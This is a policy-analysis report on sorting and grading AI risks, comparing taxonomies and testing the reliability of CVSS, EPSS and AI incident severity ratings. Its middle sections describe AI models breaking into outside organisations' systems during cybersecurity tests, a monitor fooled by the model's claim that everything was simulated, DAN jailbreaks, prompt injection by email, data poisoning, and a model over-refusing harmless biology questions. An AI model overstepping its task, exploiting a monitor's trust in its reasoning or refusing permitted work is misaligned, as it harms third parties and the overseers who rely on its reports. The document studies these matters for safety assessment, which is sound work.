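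Most of the disagreement comes from different sorting rules. Jia and colleagues sort by what triggered the harm, so a deliberate attack always counts as an application risk. TC260 sorts mainly by where the weakness is. It reasons that AI, as an information technology, has unavoidable weaknesses in its models, data and equipment, which it counts as internal risks. It also reasons that AI, as a tool, can be misused, which it counts as an application risk. When an attacker exploits a weakness in a model, Jia and colleagues therefore call it an application risk, while TC260 usually calls it an internal risk.

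TC260 does not apply its rule consistently. It lists tampering with an agent's memory twice, once as poisoned data and once as a risk of using agents. It also classified AI escaping human control as an application risk in 2024, but now classifies it as a derivative risk.

### An attack needs a weakness

A jailbreak requires both a user who tries to get past the safeguards and a weakness in the model. Jia and colleagues class "DAN", the role-play text that got round ChatGPT's restrictions, as an application risk. But their card for the case lists seven technical weaknesses, five of them in the model's training or the way it generates answers. For example, the model did not keep track of its safety rules over a long conversation, so it could not recognise gradual persuasion. A developer who saw only the label "application" might leave the fix to whoever runs the chatbot.

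An assessor may also be unable to tell what triggered a failure. Suppose a supplier's document asks readers to forward it to all staff, and an AI office assistant does so. The mistake is an internal risk if the supplier was writing for human readers, but an application risk under Jia and colleagues' rule if the supplier wanted to trick the assistant. The weakness and the repair are the same in both cases.

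False training data raise the same difficulty, because a developer may never learn whether a falsehood was a website's careless error or was planted by a saboteur. TC260 puts careless errors and deliberate poisoning in the same group, so the developer can classify the problem without knowing who caused it.

How a leak of personal data is classified can affect the remedy. Accidental leaks and deliberate extraction can both happen because the model has memorised too much. But Jia and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds noise, for accidental leaks of health records, and recommend monitoring to counter theft. Differential privacy would also help against theft, but a team that handled only attacks would not see it among the measures recommended to them.

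The category a risk is placed in can also affect its grade. In their examples, the researchers rate an accidental leak of someone's hobbies as low risk, but an attacker's extraction of similarly minor information as medium risk. Attackers can repeat a successful method on thousands of people, which may justify the difference. But the scoring formula already includes the number of affected users, so an assessor can account for scale without a separate category.

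### Harm without an attacker

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find secret information on a target machine. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Nobody had attacked the models, and they were still trying to complete the exercise.

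Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company found the fourth incident, described the first three as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. This diagnosis places the fault in the application. Most of the fixes Anthropic planned were for test environments, monitoring and work with outside vendors. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also blamed avoidable human mistakes in security.

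In September, Anthropic changed its diagnosis, having decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning, which often described real systems as simulated. To test whether this explained the models' behaviour, the company replayed parts of the most serious incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task.

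Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The scenario was the same for all three, so most of the difference probably came from the models. The rates are less informative about ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also believed, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

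The open connection and the model's poor judgment were both necessary for the harm. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off. A model that stopped at the first signs of a real system would also have prevented most of the damage.

Careful configuration cannot solve the whole problem, because many useful agents need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 a live internet connection, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

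The model's poor judgment could also weaken a safeguard around it. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, based on a language model, would have caught the most serious incident. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could, because it accepted the claim in that reasoning that everything was simulated. An assessor who tested the monitor on other models could easily have overestimated how well it protected against this one.

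None of the three lists has one obvious place for these incidents. Jia and colleagues include unexpected spontaneous behaviour in their definition of internal risk, but the open connection was outside the model. TC260 lists models that break into real systems as an internal risk, and agents that start cyberattacks during a legitimate task as an application risk. It attributes the second danger to a combination of weak limits on the model, poor isolation and poor monitoring. Taiwan's entry on agents that exceed their authority comes close because it gives an incomplete goal as one cause, and none of Anthropic's instructions had specified which systems were part of the exercise.

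### Keeping one rule

One response is to keep a single sorting rule and accept some odd placements. Each case then has one entry, which makes cases easy to count and find. Sorting by trigger also separates accidents from attacks. This helps with prediction because the past rate of accidents is some guide to the future, whereas attackers change their methods when a defence works. Sorting by weakness instead lets a developer classify a fault before anyone has exploited it.

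Putting a risk under an odd heading does little damage if people know the rule for placing risks and each entry refers to related ones. It may not affect the grade either. Under China's draft standard, only an application's highest risk counts, so listing the same risk twice doesn't change the grade. In Taiwan, one possible serious harm makes a use high-risk, whichever heading the harm is listed under.

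When a harm depends on two causes, putting it under a single heading hides one of them. Classifying the test incidents as internal draws attention away from the connection, while classifying them as application risks draws attention away from the model's judgment.

### Labelling the trigger, weakness and harm

A second response is to record the trigger, the weaknesses and the harm separately. The assessor can then list more than one weakness and say who can repair each:

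| Case | Trigger | Weaknesses | Harm | Who can make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong interval between two drugs | A patient's ordinary question | False answer; no check against a medical source | Less effective treatment | Model's developer; chatbot's builder |
| Instruction hidden in an email to Copilot | An attacker | Model obeys text it should only read; application lets data out | Loss of confidential information | Model's developer; assistant's builder |
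| Poisoned training data | A saboteur | Poor checks on data; altered behaviour in the weights | Depends on what the saboteur planted | Model's developer |
| Anthropic's test incidents | An exercise with unclear limits | Open connection; reckless judgment | Break-ins at other organisations | Test's operator; model's developer |

Jia and colleagues could adopt this method with little extra work, since their card already has a field for the trigger and ten headings for technical and social causes. They lose information only when they reduce the case to one dimension.

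It is harder to decide where to stop listing weaknesses. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It chose the version without them, which employees found much more usable, and later called removing the exercises a mistake. This decision probably made the model more reckless, so an investigator could also list it, the company's priorities at the time and the competition that shaped them. One workable limit is to record only weaknesses that somebody can repair and whose repair would clearly have made the harm less likely. The training decision would meet this test, but competition between AI companies probably would not.

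### Looking at the whole system

A third response is to drop the division. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) adopts Leveson's view that a claim about software's safety means nothing without the context in which the software operates. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop also agreed that the degree of harm depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). In one of their examples, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

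*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies this view to the safety policies of leading AI developers. It argues that these policies cover the model and the boundary around it, so a developer can follow every rule and still deploy an unsafe system. From this perspective, Anthropic's investigators should have examined from the start how the model, its instructions, the connection, the monitoring and the outside vendor worked together, because searching for one faulty side could only delay them.

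Looking at the whole system can also suggest not using a language model, whereas an assessor who starts from a list of language model risks has already assumed that one will be used. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* suggests that many safety-critical settings may be better off without general-purpose AI. For instance, a hospital could look up the interval between two drugs in a checked database.

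However, a developer whose model goes into thousands of products cannot analyse each one. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of work. (Yan Jia, of the University of York, is not the Jia of the Guangzhou paper.) Upstream work covers questions that do not depend on a particular application, such as whether a model can evade human control. Downstream work examines a system in the setting where people will use it, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will encounter. This distinction still divides the work between model developers and application builders, without requiring anyone to assign each risk to one side.

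### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with few exceptions, safety questions cannot be answered by studying a model alone. Its main example is a phishing email that links to a harmful web page. The email itself may contain only an urgent deadline and the link, and the model never sees the malicious page. To be sure of refusing such requests, the model would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use the output, such as in software that scans incoming mail.

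They also predict that models trained to refuse misuse will block innocent requests. Claude Fable 5 blocked harmless biology questions, which fits this prediction. Anthropic's verification programmes partly address this problem, because they give the developer information about the user that the request may not contain.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, and they consider it weaker for prompt injection and accidents. They accept that studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed medical advice, so the wrong drug interval is not a counterexample. They also make an exception for material that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children. At first they made the same exception for nonconsensual sexual images of adults, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the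 person consented.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that whether to intervene in the model or in the system and its surroundings should be decided case by case. Intervening in the model makes sense, for example, when its weights are published, because anyone can then remove its filters. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) consider careful selection of the training data and an audit by testers with full access the two most important measures for such models.

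In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the rate of severely harmful actions varied widely between models in the same scenario, which supports O'Keefe's reply in the case of agents. This result does not undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's point about deceptive emails, where a malicious person hides the purpose of a request. But when an agent causes harm by itself, replacing the model can greatly reduce the risk even if nothing else changes.

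### When the placement decides who must act

Placing a risk in the wrong dimension matters most when the placement determines who has to fix the problem. Under Anthropic's July diagnosis, most of the work fell to the people who built, ran and monitored the tests. After the September diagnosis, the company also tested its models for biased reasoning and recklessness before release, and put more weight on training them to stop. If it had kept to the first diagnosis, it might have sealed its test environments and paid too little attention to the same weakness in its next model.

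The problem is harder to correct when the model and the application belong to different companies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that an application's owner often relies on another company's model and may have no control over its updates. If their contract classifies prompt injection as an application risk, the developer can leave it to an owner who cannot retrain the model. If it is classified as an internal risk, the owner may wait for a better model and leave the assistant with permissions it does not need.

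Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that could help, the least-cost avoider, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In Anthropic's tests, closing the connection would have been cheaper and more reliable than retraining the model, so whoever ran the test environment would bear the first duty.

The answer changes when many organisations use the same model. If 1,000 organisations use it and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaving a connection open by mistake, ten will do so on average, and the chance that none will is less than one in 20,000. A developer that knows its model is reckless therefore cannot rely on every customer to configure it safely, whereas retraining the model once would reduce the danger for all of them. Each customer should still check its own connection, so the risk register should name a person at both the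 developer and the customer.

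## How reliable are the grades?

Grades are unreliable if assessors give the same risk different grades, or if they agree on a grade that has little to do with the harm that follows. For example, two people may both call the payments agent low risk, but the company can still lose money to a hidden instruction. Researchers have studied both problems for ordinary software flaws. For AI risks, they have started to measure agreement but have hardly begun to compare grades with later harm.

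### Scoring the same flaw twice

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS to score four software flaws each. The participants had used the system for 6.5 years on average, and most found the descriptions of the flaws clear. They still disagreed on basic questions in version 3.1:

| Question | Flaw | Answers |
|---|---|---|
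| From where can the attacker reach the system? | Malicious download through Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local |
| From where can the attacker reach the system? | Malformed document opened in Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network |
| Does another person have to do something? | Attack code stored on a web page | 58% yes, 42% no |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | About 60% no and 40% yes for each |

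The question about spreading harm also accounted for most of the gap between the two scores for the Copilot email flaw. One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Version 4.0 replaces this question with separate ratings for damage to other systems, which may reduce the disagreement.

In the official CVSS examples, visiting the web page counts as an action by the victim. By the same reasoning, asking Copilot an ordinary question arguably counts too, and counting it would lower both scores.

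Nine months later, 59 of the participants again scored two of the flaws they had originally assessed, and 68 per cent of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated scores, 43 per cent were in a different band from the original.

Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced users argue about, so people may score the rest of CVSS more consistently. But they cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which participants used version 2 to score flaws that were mostly chosen at random. In that study, 38 per cent of the ratings differed in severity from those in the US database.

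Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent of the participants had never read them. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to get a low score, so that score only reflected an opinion the participant already had.

### How far experts agree about AI incidents

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to label reports from the AI Incident Database. It now rates severity for 13 types of harm, including physical, psychological and financial harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately labelled ten incidents, using an earlier list of ten types of harm. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56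 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act.

Kappa, which Jia and colleagues also used, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for anything worse. The weighted version suits ordered levels because it penalises large disagreements more:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

MIT's version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels, so a gap of one level counts as 1 and a gap of three levels counts as 9. By the usual convention, 0.31 is "fair" agreement, 0.56 is "moderate", and anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect".

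These labels can mislead, because kappa also depends on how varied the cases are. Suppose two people sort incidents into "harmful" and "harmless" and agree on 90 per cent of them. If each calls half the incidents harmful, kappa is 0.8. If each calls only a tenth harmful, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa falls to 0.44. Most incidents probably cause only a few of the ten types of harm, so the MIT reviewers' kappa of 0.31 may understate how often they agreed. There were also only ten incidents, so changing one label for the EU risk level would move the simple rate of agreement by ten percentage points.

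Other tasks have produced much higher figures. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of AI services by technical cause, using a rulebook that two raters had tested and revised. A recheck of 31 failures gave a kappa of 0.89. Deciding whether a failure came from the infrastructure or the model's configuration is probably easier than deciding how serious a harm was. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect 1.00 between its author and one engineer on 20 incidents. But two people who agree on only 86 per cent of cases in the long run would have about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on all 20.

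Severity is even harder to rate for harms that haven't happened yet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. They disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without past cases, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The top five risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

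The scale is part of the difficulty. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad. A loss of $50 billion fell into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so two experts who both expected that loss could have chosen different levels.

### Language models as assessors

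A language model can classify thousands of incident reports that nobody has time to classify by hand, and some models give consistent labels when run again. When MIT ran eight models three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same label 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Several models also matched the reviewers' agreed severity ratings at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other. However, this comparison favours the models, because the reviewers were compared on ratings they had made separately, while the models were compared with ratings the reviewers had discussed and corrected. A fairer standard would be how well a third expert, working alone, matched the agreed ratings.

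The models did worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight had a negative kappa. MIT added five clarifications to the instructions, and Opus 4.6 then reached the human level. But Opus 4.6 had proposed the clarifications after reading the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. MIT plans to keep a separate set of incidents to check this.

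Using several models does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models sort 6,639 incidents into OWASP's categories. A human reviewer then examined 1,200 incidents and overrode the models' consensus on 553 of them. Only about 13 per cent of the incidents that the models filed under weaknesses in document indexes belonged there.

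The sample included incidents on which the models had disagreed, so the 553 corrections do not mean that unanimous models are wrong almost half the time. The only reviewer could also have been wrong. Before seeing the models' answers, the reviewer had disagreed with about 900 of them, so the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer at least 350 times. Perhaps the models' answers revealed something the reviewer had missed, or perhaps the reviewer deferred to them.

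Models can also disagree when they have the same instructions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), seven models used one rulebook to classify 186 research claims in two ways. Their agreement was 0.66 for one classification and 0.56 for the other on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters.

An organisation that sends disputed cases to experts, as Jia and colleagues did, can look for errors the models share with little extra work by also giving the experts a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. If the experts find no mistakes in 100 such cases, the error rate among all the agreed cases is probably below 3 per cent.

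### Do high scores predict attacks?

Security teams can compare CVSS with what attackers later do. They can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of an attack on a given flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs include published attack code, online discussion and the flaw's CVSS ratings. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, by a company that helped to create EPSS, compares two rules for choosing which flaws to fix:

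| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of those that attackers used within 30 days | Share of all attacked flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | About 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS, set to similar coverage | 6% | 47% | About 75% |

Fixing half of all flaws at random would cover about half of the attacked ones. A high CVSS score therefore does indicate danger, but only weakly.

An outside test of newly published flaws was less favourable to EPSS. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) assumed a team could examine only 5 per cent of flaws, using the scores available 30 days after publication. They then checked which flaws the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

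| Flaws published | Flaws examined | Later in the catalogue | Found by CVSS | Found by EPSS | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

EPSS was clearly better in 2025, but the numbers for 2026 are too small to show which is better. Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded flaws that were already in the catalogue, which probably explains part of the difference from Empirical Security's results, because it is easier to predict that attackers will keep using a flaw than that they will start. The test also used version 4 of EPSS. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, ranks attacked flaws 23 per cent better on the company's own measure.

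CVSS also separated flaws poorly at the top of its scale. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that scored 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo had to choose among these by publication date. A different choice could have raised the number found from 5 to 9, still fewer than EPSS found. OWASP's example scores for agents are similarly clustered.

FIRST designed CVSS to measure severity, so it shouldn't be judged as a prediction of attacks. EPSS estimates how likely an attack is but ignores how much damage it would do, so the two can disagree about a flaw without either being wrong. But 59 per cent of the participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues said they used CVSS to set priorities, and for that they also need to know how likely an attack is.

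### Has anyone tested AI risk grades against harm?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI applications with high grades go on to cause more harm than those with low grades. The closest study is Lambros and Wilson's comparison of two rankings of AI risks, one from a vote by about 29 practitioners and one from the estimated number of incidents. The weighted kappa between the rankings was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. The practitioners ranked poisoned agent memory fourth, but it came 16th by estimated incidents.

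The practitioners may still be right. Attacks on agents' memory are new, so few could have reached a public database. The incident ranking also does not account for how much harm each incident did. Both rankings cover kinds of risk, so they cannot show whether a particular hospital's chatbot was graded correctly.

Some data exist for a better test. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an MIT dataset of 1,498 incidents, each with severity ratings and an EU risk level. *RiskNet* (2026) also gives EU levels to incidents in the news. An analyst could check whether incidents involving high-risk systems were more severe. But in MIT's data, a language model assigns both the severity ratings and the risk level after reading about the harm, so a shocking outcome may raise both. A fair test needs grades that assessors recorded before the incidents happened.

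Testing the grades also requires data on systems that caused no harm, which incident databases leave out. If 100 high-risk applications cause 10 incidents and 1,000 low-risk ones cause 20, the database will contain twice as many incidents from low-risk applications, even though a high-risk application is five times as likely to cause one.

The EU levels are hard to test this way. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that legislators defined them from the top down and that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk. Researchers therefore have no numerical prediction to check.

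The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects news reports of AI incidents, is working on better records. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria that countries can use to describe incidents in the same way. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. That share depends on what journalists write about as well as what goes wrong.

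### Why a proper test is hard

EPSS can learn from the roughly 12,000 flaws that attackers use each month. Records contain far fewer AI incidents, and these are hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor and found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

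When serious incidents are rare, even a large difference in risk is hard to detect. Suppose 2 per cent of high-risk applications and 1 per cent of low-risk ones cause a serious incident in a year. Researchers would have to follow about 2,300 applications in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Most harm also goes unreported. The EU's AI Act includes duties to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not require authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few developers of the most advanced models, and only the most serious events. If hospitals report problems more carefully than shops do, medical chatbots will look more dangerous than shop chatbots even if they are not.

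Growing use can also hide an improvement. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots in the United States encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought help with thoughts of self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which the chatbot responded badly fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, but they show why researchers cannot test a grade by counting incidents unless they also know how much people use the system.

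A correct grade can look wrong if people act on it. Suppose 10 per cent of high-risk applications would cause an incident without safeguards, and their owners respond to the grade by adding protection that cuts this to 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of the unprotected low-risk applications cause incidents, the high-risk group now looks safer. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing incidents with grades for residual risk, which take the safeguards into account.

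Finally, the models keep changing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. A hospital that graded a chatbot built on the first model would have had about five months of records before the next version came out. Researchers could combine records from several versions, but they would have to assume that the risk stayed much the same.

Staged attacks give results within days, so a tester can check, before the model changes, whether applications with worse grades are easier to break into. They are much less useful for studying harm that builds up slowly in ordinary work. A tester can send an office assistant a thousand hostile emails in an afternoon, but that is too little time to reproduce how nurses gradually stop checking a chatbot that is usually right.
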